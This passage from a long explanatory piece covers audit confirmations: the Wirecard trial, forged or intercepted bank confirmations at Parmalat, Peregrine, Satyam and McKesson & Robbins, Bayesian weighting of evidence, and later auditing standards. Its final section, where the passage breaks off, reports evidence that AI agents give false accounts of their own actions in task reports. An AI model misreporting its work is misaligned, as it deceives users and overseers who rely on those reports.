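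Dierlamm's argument is somewhat persuasive, since Braun lost most of his fortune when the shares collapsed. It is less persuasive about KPMG, because by October 2019 the allegations were so public that refusing an investigation would also have been damaging. Someone who expected the partners to withhold their data might have thought the risk of an investigation acceptable.

In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that extensive investigations had produced nothing to support Braun's theory, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. He saw no evidence that the TPA business was real or that anyone had embezzled its profits. He also warned the defendants that if the court convicts them, it could confiscate what they earned from the crime. This would be almost €39 million for Braun and a little over €6 million for Bellenhaus.

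The failure to find evidence of the reported business is a strong reason to conclude that it never existed, though a failed search does not always justify that conclusion. According to internal documents, a single partner handled about €350 million of payments a month from its main customers. A business of that size would have left records with merchants, banks and card networks in several countries, and Marsalek could hardly have removed them all. Braun has every reason to find those records and has had more than six years to do so.

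The court has not yet given its verdict. On 3 December 2026, the 298th day of the trial, it discussed the remaining timetable, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Prosecutors are due to make their closing speech on 10 December. Braun, in custody since July 2020, wants to speak for a whole day before the verdict planned for January.

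## How an external confirmation works and how it has been defeated

EY finally used the ordinary procedure for checking a bank balance when it contacted the two Philippine banks in June 2020. The procedure works only if the auditor's question reaches the right person and a genuine answer gets back to the auditor, and fraudsters have interfered with both steps.

### The steps

Under the PCAOB's current standard, an auditor who wants to confirm a balance goes through roughly these steps:

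1. The auditor chooses which item to confirm. A company with something to hide would offer its genuine accounts.
2. The auditor looks for a confirming party who knows the answer and has no strong reason to give a false one. If fraud is a particular worry, the auditor may write to a specific person or department.
3. The auditor makes sure that the address is right. The safest way is to look it up somewhere the company does not control, such as a public register or the bank's own website.
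4. The auditor sends the request. The company may have to give the bank permission to answer, but it should not handle the mailing.
5. The confirming party replies straight to the auditor. If the reply goes to the company first, the auditor asks the confirming party to send it again.
6. The auditor checks the reply for signs of tampering, such as an unfamiliar return address, a missing signature or no trace of the original request. The auditor also investigates any difference from the company's figures, which auditors call an *exception*.
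7. If no usable reply comes, the auditor chases it and then tries other procedures.

Many exceptions have innocent explanations. A customer who mailed a check on 30 December will report owing nothing at year-end, while the company still lists the debt because the check arrived in January. The auditor can resolve the difference by finding the payment in the bank's January records.

A spoken answer, like the one KPMG got from a branch employee in the Philippines, does not count as a reply under these rules.

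The other procedures depend on what the auditor is trying to confirm. The auditor can check cash by viewing the account on the bank's secure website, and money that customers owe by looking for later payments, shipping documents or signed contracts. These documents often come from the company's own files, so they can be much weaker evidence than the reply they replace. The PCAOB also expects the auditor to consider whether a missing reply makes fraud more likely.

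### Positive, negative and blank-form requests

A *positive* request asks the recipient to reply whether or not they agree with the company's figure, while a *negative* request asks for a reply only if they disagree. Negative requests take less work, because the auditor can send thousands and follow up only on the disagreements, but the auditor cannot tell a recipient who agreed from one who threw the letter away. They are especially poor at catching invented customers, because nobody exists to dispute the figure. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence by themselves, but it allows them alongside other tests, for example when a company has many small, similar balances and the auditor has good reason to expect few errors.

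A *blank form* is a positive request that leaves the amount for the recipient to fill in. This makes it harder to sign without checking, as the Singapore director did with his seven letters about Strategic's balances. But blank forms take more effort to answer, so fewer people may return them, and the auditor then has to use other procedures more often.

### Parmalat's forged letter

The Italian dairy company Parmalat reported that at the end of 2002 its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, had €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. According to the SEC, Bonlat's auditors certified its financial statements relying on a letter in which the bank seemed to confirm this. The account did not exist, and the letter was forged.

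The letter was dated 6 March 2003. More than nine months later, on 17 December, the auditing firm Grant Thornton asked the bank about the account, and the same day the bank replied that Bonlat did not have one, according to the news report *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* Parmalat admitted the gap two days later, and by the end of the month a court had declared its main operating company insolvent.

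The SEC did not explain in its complaint how the forged letter reached the auditors. However it arrived, the auditors could have checked whether the bank had sent it by contacting the bank through an address or phone number that did not come from the letter.

According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, Parmalat's finance chief, Fausto Tonna, later admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented and that its bank account statements were fabricated. Parmalat gave Bonlat about €1.5 billion of nonexistent assets when it created the company in 1998, and by September 2003 Bonlat had €8.6 billion of assets that nobody could substantiate.

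By 2001, some investors had noticed that Parmalat kept borrowing although it claimed to have plenty of cash. They asked the company and learned that the finance chief had "confirmed" that most of the cash was in good European investments. The investors had few ways to check this, because a bank would not normally discuss a customer's account with them. The auditors were in a much better position because they could have asked the company to authorize the bank to reply.

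### Peregrine's post office box

Peregrine Financial Group was an American futures broker that kept customers' money in an account at a U.S. Bank branch in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, eventually claimed that the account held more than $200 million, but its average balance from May 2005 onward was about $15.7 million.

Peregrine's auditor was Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, an accountant who worked alone. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, permanently barred her from practicing before it, it faulted her for letting Peregrine's staff prepare the confirmation request and decide where it should go (CFTC, 2013). They gave her the form and an envelope, and she mailed the form to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He filled in the false balance, forged a bank employee's signature and sent the form back. Since she had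 mailed the request herself and received an answer, the procedure would have looked correct to anyone who did not check the address.

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, also sent forms to the bank, and Wasendorf intercepted those too. The broker's auditor and the NFA could therefore each have been reassured by the other's checks, even though Wasendorf was answering both.

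According to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against U.S. Bank, a banker at the branch received one of the NFA's forms, even though the form listed Wasendorf's post office box as the bank's address. In May 2011 she returned it to the NFA with the correct balance of $7.1 million. She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy, so he made a version showing $218,650,550 and sent the NFA that too.

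If this is right, the NFA had two answers about the same account that differed by more than $211 million. It could have found out which was genuine by calling the branch on a number that appeared on neither form, but the fraud went on for another 14 months.

The banker's part in this shows that a confirming party can be honest and still help a fraudster. Wasendorf had been a valued customer for over 30 years, and at his request the bank had noted in its computer system that no balance confirmations were authorized for the account. The CFTC also alleged that the banker had seen a Peregrine financial statement for August 2004 that put the account at about $90 million, although it never held more than $54 million. She later admitted the figure was "high". An auditor who talked to her instead of mailing a form might have learned a lot.

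The post office box scheme stopped working in 2012, when Peregrine's balances were confirmed electronically. According to slides by Fox (2012), U.S. Bank then confirmed a balance of about $6 million for 31 December 2011, while Peregrine's bank statement showed about $220 million. Fox had a commercial interest in the story because he founded Confirmation.com, which sells electronic confirmations. But his figure is consistent with the CFTC's when it sued Peregrine that July. Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial* reports that the broker had claimed more than $220 million during an NFA audit that month and actually held about $5.1 million.

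Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July 2012 and left a note confessing to the fraud. He had taken more than $215 million, and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

### Electronic intermediaries

An electronic intermediary passes requests and replies between auditors and confirming parties. Its main advantage is that it can verify once who represents a bank, so each auditor does not have to find the bank's address separately. An auditor who uses an intermediary relies on it to have verified this correctly.

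The PCAOB therefore requires the auditor to find out how the intermediary prevents people from intercepting or altering messages, and whether those controls work. The auditor must also check whether the audited company can override the controls, for example because it owns part of the intermediary. If it can, the auditor has to send the requests another way.

An intermediary would have made Wasendorf's trick much harder, but it cannot make a confirming party tell the truth. If Wirecard's trustee, Citadelle, had registered with one, its false confirmations would still have reached the auditor through the secure channel.

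### Satyam's two sets of bank letters

Satyam Computer Services was a large Indian technology company whose chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed to fraud on 7 January 2009. He wrote that ₹5,040 crore of the ₹5,361 crore of cash and bank balances in its books did not exist. (A crore is ten million, and the missing money was worth about $1 billion.)

Satyam's auditors were Indian member firms of the PricewaterhouseCoopers network that used the name Price Waterhouse. The PCAOB (2011) found that they had let Satyam's managers send the confirmation requests to the banks and bring back the supposed replies, which broke the rules and the auditors' own plan. The SEC (2011) found that staff across the Indian firms "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to the companies they audited. The firms settled both cases without admitting or denying the findings.

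According to the 2018 *Order under Sections 11(1), 11(4) and 11B* from India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), about three-quarters of the money in Satyam's current accounts was supposedly at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda. The branch told SEBI that it had never received a confirmation request from Price Waterhouse. Records showed that a Satyam employee in the United States wrote to the branch instead and gave it a fax number for the reply. Price Waterhouse did write directly to some other banks, where Satyam had little or no money.

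Some banks also sent their answers straight to the auditors. SEBI's case was that this happened 13 times over six quarters, according to a tribunal ruling published by Indian Kanoon, a legal database. These examples come from SEBI's order and from a New York Times report that TaxGuru reposted:

| Bank and date | Balance the bank reported directly | Balance according to Satyam |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas, March 2007 | $11.2 million | $108.6 million |
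| Citibank, March 2008 | $330,172 | $152.9 million |
| BNP Paribas, September 2008 | ₹8.64 crore | ₹468 crore |

In the September 2008 case, the auditors had a letter for each figure, one from the bank and one that Satyam had handed over. They added the two figures, and the total, ₹476.64 crore, matched Satyam's books.

Price Waterhouse explained that it had taken the letters to cover different deposits at different branches of the same bank. This was possible, and would have made it correct to add the amounts, but SEBI found that the auditors had never received direct letters from more than one branch of any bank. The letters from Satyam also left out the account numbers that the auditors had asked for, and one, supposedly from ICICI Bank, did not mention Satyam. The auditors could have asked BNP Paribas whether it held another ₹468 crore.

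Price Waterhouse also argued, fairly, that banks were slow to answer auditors, but SEBI found no evidence that the firm had followed up with any bank. One member of the audit team testified that they asked Satyam why direct replies were missing, did not pursue the matter, and relied on deposit receipts and letters that Satyam supplied. The receipts appear to have been forged too.

In 2008 the auditors did not ask Satyam's customers to confirm what they owed, because few had replied in earlier years. They instead checked invoices and later payments, relying on records that Satyam had falsified. Satyam had put 7,561 fake invoices into its system, by SEBI's count, and had forged bank statements showing that customers had paid them.

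During the 2008 audit, a partner from another firm in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network warned the team that its cash confirmations looked seriously deficient. The SEC concluded that the fraud could have been discovered that summer if the team had acted on the warning.

SEBI banned the Price Waterhouse firms from auditing listed companies for two years. An appeal tribunal overturned the ban in September 2019 but partly upheld an order to give up fees, according to The Wire's *Satyam Scam*. SEBI then took the case to India's Supreme Court, Business Standard reported.

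### How much a reply is worth

In all three frauds, and at Wirecard, a bank gave the right answer once a genuine request reached it. That is encouraging, but these cases don't give a success rate for confirmations, because they include only frauds that people eventually discovered. They leave out forged replies that nobody ever questioned and the many honest replies about correct balances. Customers may also be less careful than banks, because a customer whose bill is too low has a reason not to mention it.

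Even without measured rates, it is possible to work out how much a record should change an auditor's mind. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(record if true) / P(record if false)

The *prior odds* are the odds that the claim is true before the auditor sees the record, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterward. P(record if true) is the probability of getting that record if the claim is true, and P(record if false) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The strength of the evidence is the first probability divided by the second. If this ratio is 1, the record doesn't change the odds, however official it looks.

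Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's cash exists, which is odds of 4 to 1. The probabilities in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| What the auditor gets | Probability if the cash exists | Probability if it does not | Ratio | Chance that the cash exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank statement from the company | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 81% |
| A confirmation directly from the bank | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 99.5% |
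| A denial directly from the bank | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 4% |
| No usable reply from the bank | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 67% |

A bank statement barely changes the odds that the cash exists, raising them from 4 to 1 to about 4.17 to 1 (4 × 0.99 / 0.95), or 81%, because a company that invented the cash would almost certainly have a statement ready. A direct confirmation from the bank raises the odds to 190 to 1 (4 × 0.95 / 0.02), because a bank would rarely confirm money it did not have, though an accomplice or a clerical error could produce a false confirmation. A denial lowers the odds to about 0.044 to 1, because a bank would very seldom deny holding money that was there.

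The last row follows from the others. If the cash exists, the bank confirms it 95% of the time and denies it 1% of the time, which leaves 4% for no usable reply. If the cash does not exist, the same subtraction leaves 8%. On these assumptions, the lack of a usable reply is weak evidence that the cash does not exist. If the auditor then accepts a bank statement from the company, their confidence that the cash exists rises only to about 68%, which is still below the 80% they started with.

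Direct evidence also settles disagreements. A more suspicious colleague who starts at 50% would reach about 98% after a direct confirmation, close to the first auditor's 99.5%. After seeing only the company's statement, the colleague would be at 51% and the first auditor at 81%, about as far apart as before.

All of this depends on the reply coming directly from the bank. Suppose that a company with no cash has a one in ten chance of controlling the confirmation address, as Wasendorf did, and that whoever controls it sends a false confirmation 95% of the time. The probability of getting a confirmation when there is no cash then rises from 0.02 to 0.113, and the auditor's confidence that the cash exists reaches 97% instead of 99.5%. If the company is certain to control the address, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the auditor's confidence stays at the initial 80%. Checking an address takes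 a few minutes and is well worth the time.

The rule also helps when two answers conflict, such as a denial from the bank and a confirmation that the company handed over. If the auditor gives the company's letter the same weight as its bank statement, the chance that the cash exists is still only about 4%. Satyam's auditors could reasonably have put the chance higher if they thought BNP Paribas answered separately for each branch, but then the sensible next step was to ask the bank whether it did.

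### Several documents from one source

A company statement with a ratio of 1.04 is weak evidence, but many of them together may seem strong. If an auditor multiplied the ratios for 100 such statements, an 80% chance would become 99.6%, slightly higher than a direct confirmation from the bank would make it.

That calculation is wrong because the ratios can be multiplied only if each document gives the forger a fresh chance to fail. After the first document, the auditor has to ask how likely the second is *given the first*. A forger who has made one document can easily make the next, as with Madoff's matching confirmations and statements, so every ratio after the first is very close to 1.

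Different kinds of document can also come from the same source. Price Waterhouse defended its work on Satyam partly by arguing that the bank letters agreed with the deposit receipts and that the deposits appeared on the monthly bank statements. SEBI alleged that the receipts and the statements came from the chairman's office. If so, all three kinds of document came from Satyam.

Better additional evidence comes from a record that someone else has a reason to keep accurate. In India, banks withhold tax on the interest they pay and issue certificates for it. Satyam had recorded interest on deposits that did not exist, and SEBI alleged that the tax in its books differed greatly from the tax it claimed back in its return. The auditors had supposedly never examined the certificates. Satyam could have forged the certificates, but the tax authority would have had its own record of what the banks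 had paid in.

### Starting from the books and starting from outside

The confirmations described so far all began with an entry in the company's books, so they tested whether recorded items existed and not whether anything had been left out. But fraudsters often hide debts as well as invent assets.

Parmalat did both. It reported debt of €6.4 billion at the end of September 2003, when it owed at least €14.3 billion. If an auditor had picked loans from its books and asked the lenders about them, every lender might have confirmed the balance, and the auditor would still have missed at least €7.9 billion. To test completeness, the auditor had to start from evidence outside the books. For example, Parmalat claimed to have bought back €2.9 billion of its own bonds, but they were still outstanding. An auditor who began with the bondholders could have found debts that were missing from the balance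 sheet.

Confirmations can help with completeness if the auditor asks a wider question. The auditor can ask a bank about every account, loan and guarantee the company has there, rather than only the account on the company's list. A blank form suits this well, since the auditor cannot fill in the amount of a debt they do not know about. The auditor can also write to regular suppliers to whom the company claims to owe nothing.

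An auditor can use one bank statement for both tests. SEBI alleged that ₹1,425 crore had come into Satyam's bank accounts in 2007 and 2008 without appearing in its main accounting system. An auditor who looked for Satyam's recorded receipts on a genuine bank statement would have found that many were invented, and would have found the unrecorded money by looking for the statement's deposits in the accounts. But the monthly statements Satyam supplied had extra entries to match its false books, so the auditor would have needed to get the statement from the bank.

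Completeness is the harder of the two to test, because the auditor has to know where to look. Even if every bank on a company's list answers truthfully about every account, the company may have borrowed from a bank that is not on the list.

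## How auditing standards came to require outside evidence

Since 1939, when a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins embarrassed the profession, American auditors have had to ask a company's customers directly what they owe. That requirement was almost 70 years old when Madoff confessed. But US standards did not specifically require auditors to confirm cash until 2025.

### McKesson & Robbins

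McKesson & Robbins was a large and mostly genuine business, but in late 1938 its foreign trade in crude drugs, the raw materials for medicines, turned out to be invented. The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national association, summarized the early testimony in a confidential letter to its members. The company's December 1937 balance sheet listed $25.8 million owed by customers and $44.3 million of inventory, but about $9 million of the customer debts and about $10 million of the inventory did not exist.

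The company's president, its assistant treasurer and the head of its stock department were brothers using assumed names, and a fourth brother allegedly helped from outside. On paper, the trade worked like this:

1. Five Canadian suppliers sold drugs to McKesson & Robbins and stored them until it found buyers.
2. A sales agency, W. W. Smith & Co., sold the drugs to customers abroad.
3. A private Canadian finance house, Manning & Company, collected the customers' money, paid the suppliers and sent McKesson & Robbins monthly statements.

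All seven firms were fronts run by accomplices. Since Manning supposedly handled both the receipts and the payments, the trade could grow on paper without money passing through an ordinary bank, much like Wirecard's TPA business.

The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, or about ten years of one person's time. They compared the ledgers with invoices, shipping notices and Manning's statements, but the conspirators had forged all of these.

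The auditors also had what looked like outside evidence for the inventory. Until 1934 the drugs were supposedly in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and the auditors relied on stock sheets that employees had signed. After that the drugs were supposedly in Canada, and the five suppliers mailed confirmations of the quantities directly to the auditors' offices. This was the right way to send confirmations, but the suppliers were fake companies.

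The auditors did not write to the customers. They discussed doing so with the president, who asked them not to, and they agreed because the foreign accounts seemed to be in excellent condition. More than 700 balances showed no bad debts, and large payments had arrived after the end of the year, but the evidence for those payments came from Manning. W. W. Smith had also guaranteed losses of up to $900,000, only about a tenth of the fictitious debts.

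A favorable credit report on W. W. Smith's supposed parent company in Liverpool carried the name of Dun & Bradstreet, a real credit agency. The report was apparently worthless or forged too, and the auditors could have asked the agency about it.

### The 1939 rules

Later in 1939 the Institute adopted Statement on Auditing Procedure No. 1. It required auditors to confirm receivables (money that customers owe) directly with the customers, and to be present when a company counted its inventory, if these steps were practicable and reasonable. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors also had to disclose in their reports if they had not confirmed receivables.

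Confirmation was a known technique before the McKesson & Robbins fraud made it an obligation. The PCAOB's history of the subject, in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), mentions a 1912 textbook by Robert Montgomery that discussed confirming bank deposits and receivables.

The new rules might not have stopped the fraud that prompted them. An auditor who went to Bridgeport before 1935 would have found no drugs, but by 1937 the company no longer claimed to keep any there. Letters to customers would have been a better test, because the conspirators had managed to answer for five suppliers but would have found it much harder to answer for hundreds of foreign customers.

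At the hearings, the SEC's lawyers had also asked whether auditors should independently check that the companies their clients deal with exist and can meet their obligations. The 1939 rules did not require this. EY faced the same question in 2015, when its colleagues in Manila could not establish that Wirecard's partner PayEasy was active.

### From the 1991 standard to AS 2310

The American accounting profession rewrote its confirmation standard in 1991. The PCAOB adopted that text as an interim standard when it began work in 2003, and it stayed in force for more than 20 years. Under the standard, auditors would normally confirm receivables and had to keep control of the requests and replies. It did not cover cash, though many larger firms required or recommended that their staff confirm it.

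The PCAOB asked for views on a replacement in April 2009 and published a proposal in July 2010. The proposal would have required auditors to confirm cash as well as receivables. Critics objected that it had too many detailed requirements and would produce many more confirmation letters without better evidence. The PCAOB never adopted it. The board issued a new proposal in December 2022 and adopted the current standard, AS 2310, on 28 September 2023.

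One reason for the change was that the old standard was written for paper letters, while many banks now answer auditors only through an electronic intermediary. The other was poor work by auditors. PCAOB inspectors had found auditors at both large and small firms who let a company's staff send or receive confirmations, or who did not consider checking where an electronic reply had come from.

Much of this audit work already violated the old rules. The 1991 standard required Satyam's auditors to control their bank confirmations, just as the new one would. A clearer rule may help auditors who misunderstood the old one, but it does much less to correct those who ignored it. The PCAOB said it did not expect the new standard to eliminate the deficiencies its inspectors find.

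### What AS 2310 requires

Under PCAOB standards, when cash held by third parties is a significant account, the auditor should either confirm it or get reliable evidence by "directly accessing information maintained by a knowledgeable external source". The same applies to receivables, including a bank's loans to its customers. "Should" here means auditors must take the step unless they can show that something else served the purpose equally well.

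Direct access means the auditor looks at the outside party's own records, for example by viewing an account on a bank's secure website. A screenshot that the company emails to the auditor would not count, because the company chose it and could have altered it. Direct access can be faster than a letter, and nobody at the bank has to reply. However, the auditor must check that the website belongs to the bank, just as they would check the address on a letter.

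The standard treats cash and receivables differently when outside evidence is hard to get:

| | Cash held by third parties | Receivables |
|---|---|---|
| Normal requirement | Confirm it or access the outside party's records | Confirm them or access the outside party's records |
| If experience shows that neither is feasible | No exception | Use outside information that the company received, such as shipping documents or later payments, and record why |
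| If the risk is significant and the auditor used neither method | Tell the company's audit committee | Tell the company's audit committee |

There is no exception for cash, but the auditor does not have to confirm every account. According to the SEC notice, an auditor might pick accounts that are large or busy, that the company opened or closed during the year, or that look especially risky. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider confirming the terms of unusual transactions, including any secret side agreements.

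Negative confirmation requests, which ask the recipient to reply only if they disagree with the information given, are never enough evidence by themselves. An auditor may use an intermediary to send requests or receive replies only if the intermediary's controls work and the audited company cannot override them.

AS 2310 did not apply to Wirecard, whose shares were not registered with the SEC, but the case is a useful test of the standard. EY got confirmations of the trustee balances from the trustee, and a careless auditor might claim that doing the same meets the standard's cash requirement. The standard directs auditors to consider whether a confirming party is objective and to consider the substance of the company's arrangements with third parties. An auditor who took that seriously would probably have sought confirmation from the bank, but the standard does not explicitly rule out relying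 on a trustee's letter alone.

The specific requirement in AS 2310 would have helped even less with Madoff's client statements, because it covers cash and receivables, while most of what Madoff invented was shares, options and Treasury bills. The PCAOB lists the existence of investments as something confirmation can test, but AS 2310 lets the auditor decide whether to confirm them.

### Objections to the standard

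Accounting firms mainly complained about cost. Several thought parts of the 2022 draft were too prescriptive, such as a requirement to send a second request whenever the first went unanswered. The PCAOB relaxed that requirement, so auditors must still follow up but can do so with an automated reminder. It kept the requirement to confirm cash, which some commenters supported as long-standing good practice. If many large firms were already confirming cash, the requirement should cost them little and will change little about their audits.

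Low response rates are a harder problem because people have learned to distrust unexpected messages about their accounts, and many banks and other companies now advise customers not to answer them. The PCAOB dealt with this by allowing indirect evidence for receivables when an auditor's experience shows that confirmation is not feasible.

This is sensible for an honest company, but Satyam could have exploited it. Its auditors had stopped writing to customers because few replied, and they could still have given that reason under AS 2310. They would have had to record it and, if they saw a significant risk, tell the audit committee. They would also have needed documents from outside Satyam as well as its own invoices, but Satyam would have supplied the outside documents too.

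Auditors may also trust a confirmation too much because it looks official. To address this, the PCAOB listed warning signs that somebody may have tampered with a reply. One commenter wanted to remove one of the signs, a missing copy of the request, fearing that auditors would have to reject every reply without one. The PCAOB kept it and noted that auditors can often resolve a warning sign, for example by verifying that a bank sends all its replies from one central address.

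This answer is reasonable for forged or intercepted replies, but a dishonest confirming party can send a reply with no warning signs, as Wirecard's partners could. The only protection against that is to choose a better confirming party.

Other commenters worried that auditors would dismiss a discrepancy as an isolated mistake. The PCAOB agreed and added a note that an auditor will generally have to examine outside information to rule out a misstatement. In its example, a company lists a $20,000 invoice but the customer reports owing $18,000, because the customer overpaid another invoice and applied the extra $2,000 to this one. The auditor should look at evidence such as the customer's payments before accepting that explanation. EY would have done much better to check Citadelle's denial of the €150 million against outside evidence than to ask Wirecard to explain it.

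### The American and international alternatives

Audits of private companies and nonprofit organizations in the United States follow separate standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the successor to the institute that wrote the 1939 rules. On 14 May 2026, the AICPA announced that its Auditing Standards Board had approved a new confirmation standard (AICPA, 2026). The standard requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties "unless certain conditions exist", accepts direct access as a way to meet the requirement, and sets new conditions for negative requests. The AICPA issued it in July as Statement on Auditing Standards No. 150. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*, it applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, though auditors may adopt it earlier.

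Many other countries use or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its confirmation standard, ISA 505, explains how to confirm a balance but does not require auditors to confirm any particular kind. A related standard requires them to consider whether to seek confirmation. ISA 505 also lets auditors rely on negative requests alone if the risk is low, they have tested the company's controls, the balances are small and similar, they expect very few disagreements, and they know of no reason why recipients would ignore the requests.

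The IAASB is revising ISA 505. A March 2026 paper for Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) describes three options that the IAASB's project team considered: requiring confirmation of certain balances, requiring auditors to specifically consider confirmation for those balances, or only adding guidance. The team thought a firm requirement might encourage a "checklist" mentality and could conflict with data protection laws, especially across borders. It also thought guidance alone would look inadequate after recent frauds. That month, the IAASB chose to require auditors to specifically consider confirmation for those balances.

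In March, most members of the Australian board opposed requiring auditors to confirm cash, according to the AUASB's *Minutes 13 March 2026 Meeting* (2026), but the question came up again in June.

| | AS 2310 | AICPA's new standard | ISA 505 now | ISA 505 as the IAASB plans to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Confirm or access directly | Confirm or access directly, unless certain conditions exist | Auditor decides | Auditor must specifically consider confirming |
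| Negative requests | Never enough alone | New conditions | Enough alone if four conditions are met | Same four conditions, plus other tests |
| Timing | Years ending on or after 15 June 2025 | Periods ending on or after 15 December 2028 | In force | Final version due in early 2028 |

A duty to consider confirmation would have been a weak safeguard at Wirecard. EY could have met it by considering whether to write to the bank and citing Singapore's bank secrecy laws in its files as a reason not to. That note might have helped a reviewer spot the problem, but nobody would have had to contact the bank. The project team is right that some laws prevent banks from replying, but a standard can allow for this without leaving the whole decision to the auditor. It could, for example, require the auditor to seek the account holder's permission.

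Other planned changes would do more. AUASB (2026) reports that the project team wants auditors to consider anything they learn that makes a confirming party less credible or suggests that somebody intercepted a message. For EY, such information would have included the discovery that a man who signed for the trustee was also company secretary of one of Wirecard's partners.

The IAASB also proposes to replace a sentence saying that auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. Under the new wording, auditors would have to test a document's authenticity when they consider it significant in the circumstances, but could still assume in other cases that the document was genuine.

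A related project to revise the inventory standard has returned to the problem at McKesson & Robbins. Members of the Australian board were concerned that the revised standard might let auditors rely on a confirmation from whoever is storing the goods, according to the *Minutes of the 176th Meeting of the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board* (2026). Some wanted the safeguards in the requirements, not just in the accompanying guidance.

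In September 2026 the IAASB discussed its first full draft of the new ISA 505. According to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), it was due to review a version for public comment in December and open the consultation in February 2027. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2028 as the target for the final standard.

### The SEC's custody rule and the auditors of brokers

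After Madoff, the SEC concentrated on who holds clients' assets. In 2003, it had weakened one part of its custody rule for investment advisers by dropping surprise examinations for those whose clients got statements directly from a qualified custodian. A broker could be a qualified custodian even if it was also the adviser, and BLMIS was both broker and adviser.

In December 2009 the SEC tightened the rule. Most advisers with custody of clients' assets must now have a surprise examination every year, in which an independent accountant verifies the assets on a date the accountant chooses. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. Advisers whose only form of custody is the power to deduct their fees are exempt, and investment funds can usually send their investors audited accounts instead of having the examination.

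The SEC still let advisers hold clients' assets themselves, but it added two safeguards for those that do. The accountant must be registered with the PCAOB and subject to its regular inspections. The adviser must also get an annual report on its controls, for which the accountant must verify that the firm's records of clients' assets match those of an unrelated custodian. In Madoff's case, the accountant would have had to compare the firm's records with DTC's.

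An honest accountant who made that comparison with the full client list would have exposed Madoff. An accountant given the short list that Madoff's staff prepared for reviewers would have missed most of the clients, but the listed clients' shares would still have been missing from DTC. Unlike the examination reforms that the SEC's inspector general recommended, the rule does not depend on someone first accusing the adviser of fraud.

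Madoff's auditor had also escaped PCAOB oversight. A 2002 law required brokers' auditors to register with the PCAOB, but the SEC repeatedly postponed this for the auditors of privately owned brokers, and the last postponement covered financial years up to the end of 2008. Even after registration was required, the PCAOB could not inspect their work on brokers until Congress gave it that power in the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Brokers' auditors have had to follow PCAOB standards for financial years ending on or after 1 June 2014.

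Inspectors would probably have easily found fault with Friehling & Horowitz, a three-person firm with money invested at its client. But inspections check a sample of an auditor's work, often long afterward, so they are a slower safeguard than asking DTC about the shares.

### Germany's law after Wirecard

Germany's parliament passed the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, known by its German initials FISG, in May 2021, and most of it took effect that July. It changed the position of auditors more than their procedures:

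- Listed companies, banks and insurers must change their audit firm after ten years. Some could previously keep the same firm for 20 years or more.
- The partner in charge of such an audit must change after five years instead of seven.
- The limit on an auditor's liability for a listed company rose from €4 million to €16 million, with no limit for gross negligence.
- Listed companies must have adequate internal controls and risk management.

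The law also made the financial regulator, BaFin, solely responsible for investigating suspicious accounts from 2022. Previously, a private panel examined them first and depended on companies to cooperate. BaFin can demand information from third parties and, with a court's permission, search premises.

BaFin's right to question third parties is its most important power for obtaining outside evidence. An investigator with legal powers can demand the bank statements that KPMG considered essential but could only request. Those powers may not extend abroad, and the missing money was supposedly in Singapore and then the Philippines, so BaFin would have needed help from regulators there.

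The ten-year limit would hardly have helped at Wirecard, since EY could still have approved every set of accounts through 2018. Greater liability gives auditors a stronger reason to contact a bank, but the law does not specify how to confirm a balance.

### Did each fraud cause the later rule?

The link between fraud and reform is clearest in the oldest case, McKesson & Robbins, because the SEC notice calls the 1939 rule "a direct response" to it. The link between Wirecard and FISG is also clear, because the German government presented the law as its answer to the scandal. The SEC listed the custody rule among its "post-Madoff reforms", although it had also brought cases against other advisers for stealing clients' money. Dodd-Frank was mainly a response to the financial crisis, so Madoff can explain only a small part of it.

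Commentators are partly right when they link AS 2310, as they often do, to frauds with false confirmations. In explaining the standard's cash requirement, the PCAOB wrote that recent high-profile frauds had drawn attention to the confirmation of cash. A footnote cited two cases. The auditors of a Mexican homebuilder had misjudged replies about its cash, and EY, according to the Financial Times, had failed to check Wirecard's balances with the bank in Singapore.

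In 2010, ten years before Wirecard collapsed, the PCAOB proposed requiring auditors to confirm cash, so Wirecard may have made the idea easier to adopt but did not create it. Madoff's fraud is a less likely cause. The PCAOB's history of the standard mentions McKesson & Robbins but not Madoff, although the PCAOB began consulting four months after his arrest.

Any link between the two newest projects and a particular fraud is mostly inference. The Australian paper on ISA 505 refers to high-profile frauds and to cash without naming a company, and Wirecard, Parmalat and Satyam fit that description equally well. The AICPA cited the spread of digital tools and intermediaries as the reason for its standard, and its announcement did not mention any fraud.

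## Evidence that AI systems give false accounts of their own actions

Auditors distrust a company's own records partly because its managers may have a reason to lie. AI systems also give false or misleading accounts of what they have done, and did so in more than half of the runs in one recent test. Usually nobody can identify a motive. Most of the evidence concerns *agents*, AI models that use tools such as a command line or web browser and work through long tasks without a person approving each step. An agent usually finishes by writing a report, which may be all its user reads.

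A false account can have at least four causes:

- *A recording fault.* The log is incomplete or mislabeled, so a false report looks true or a true one looks false.
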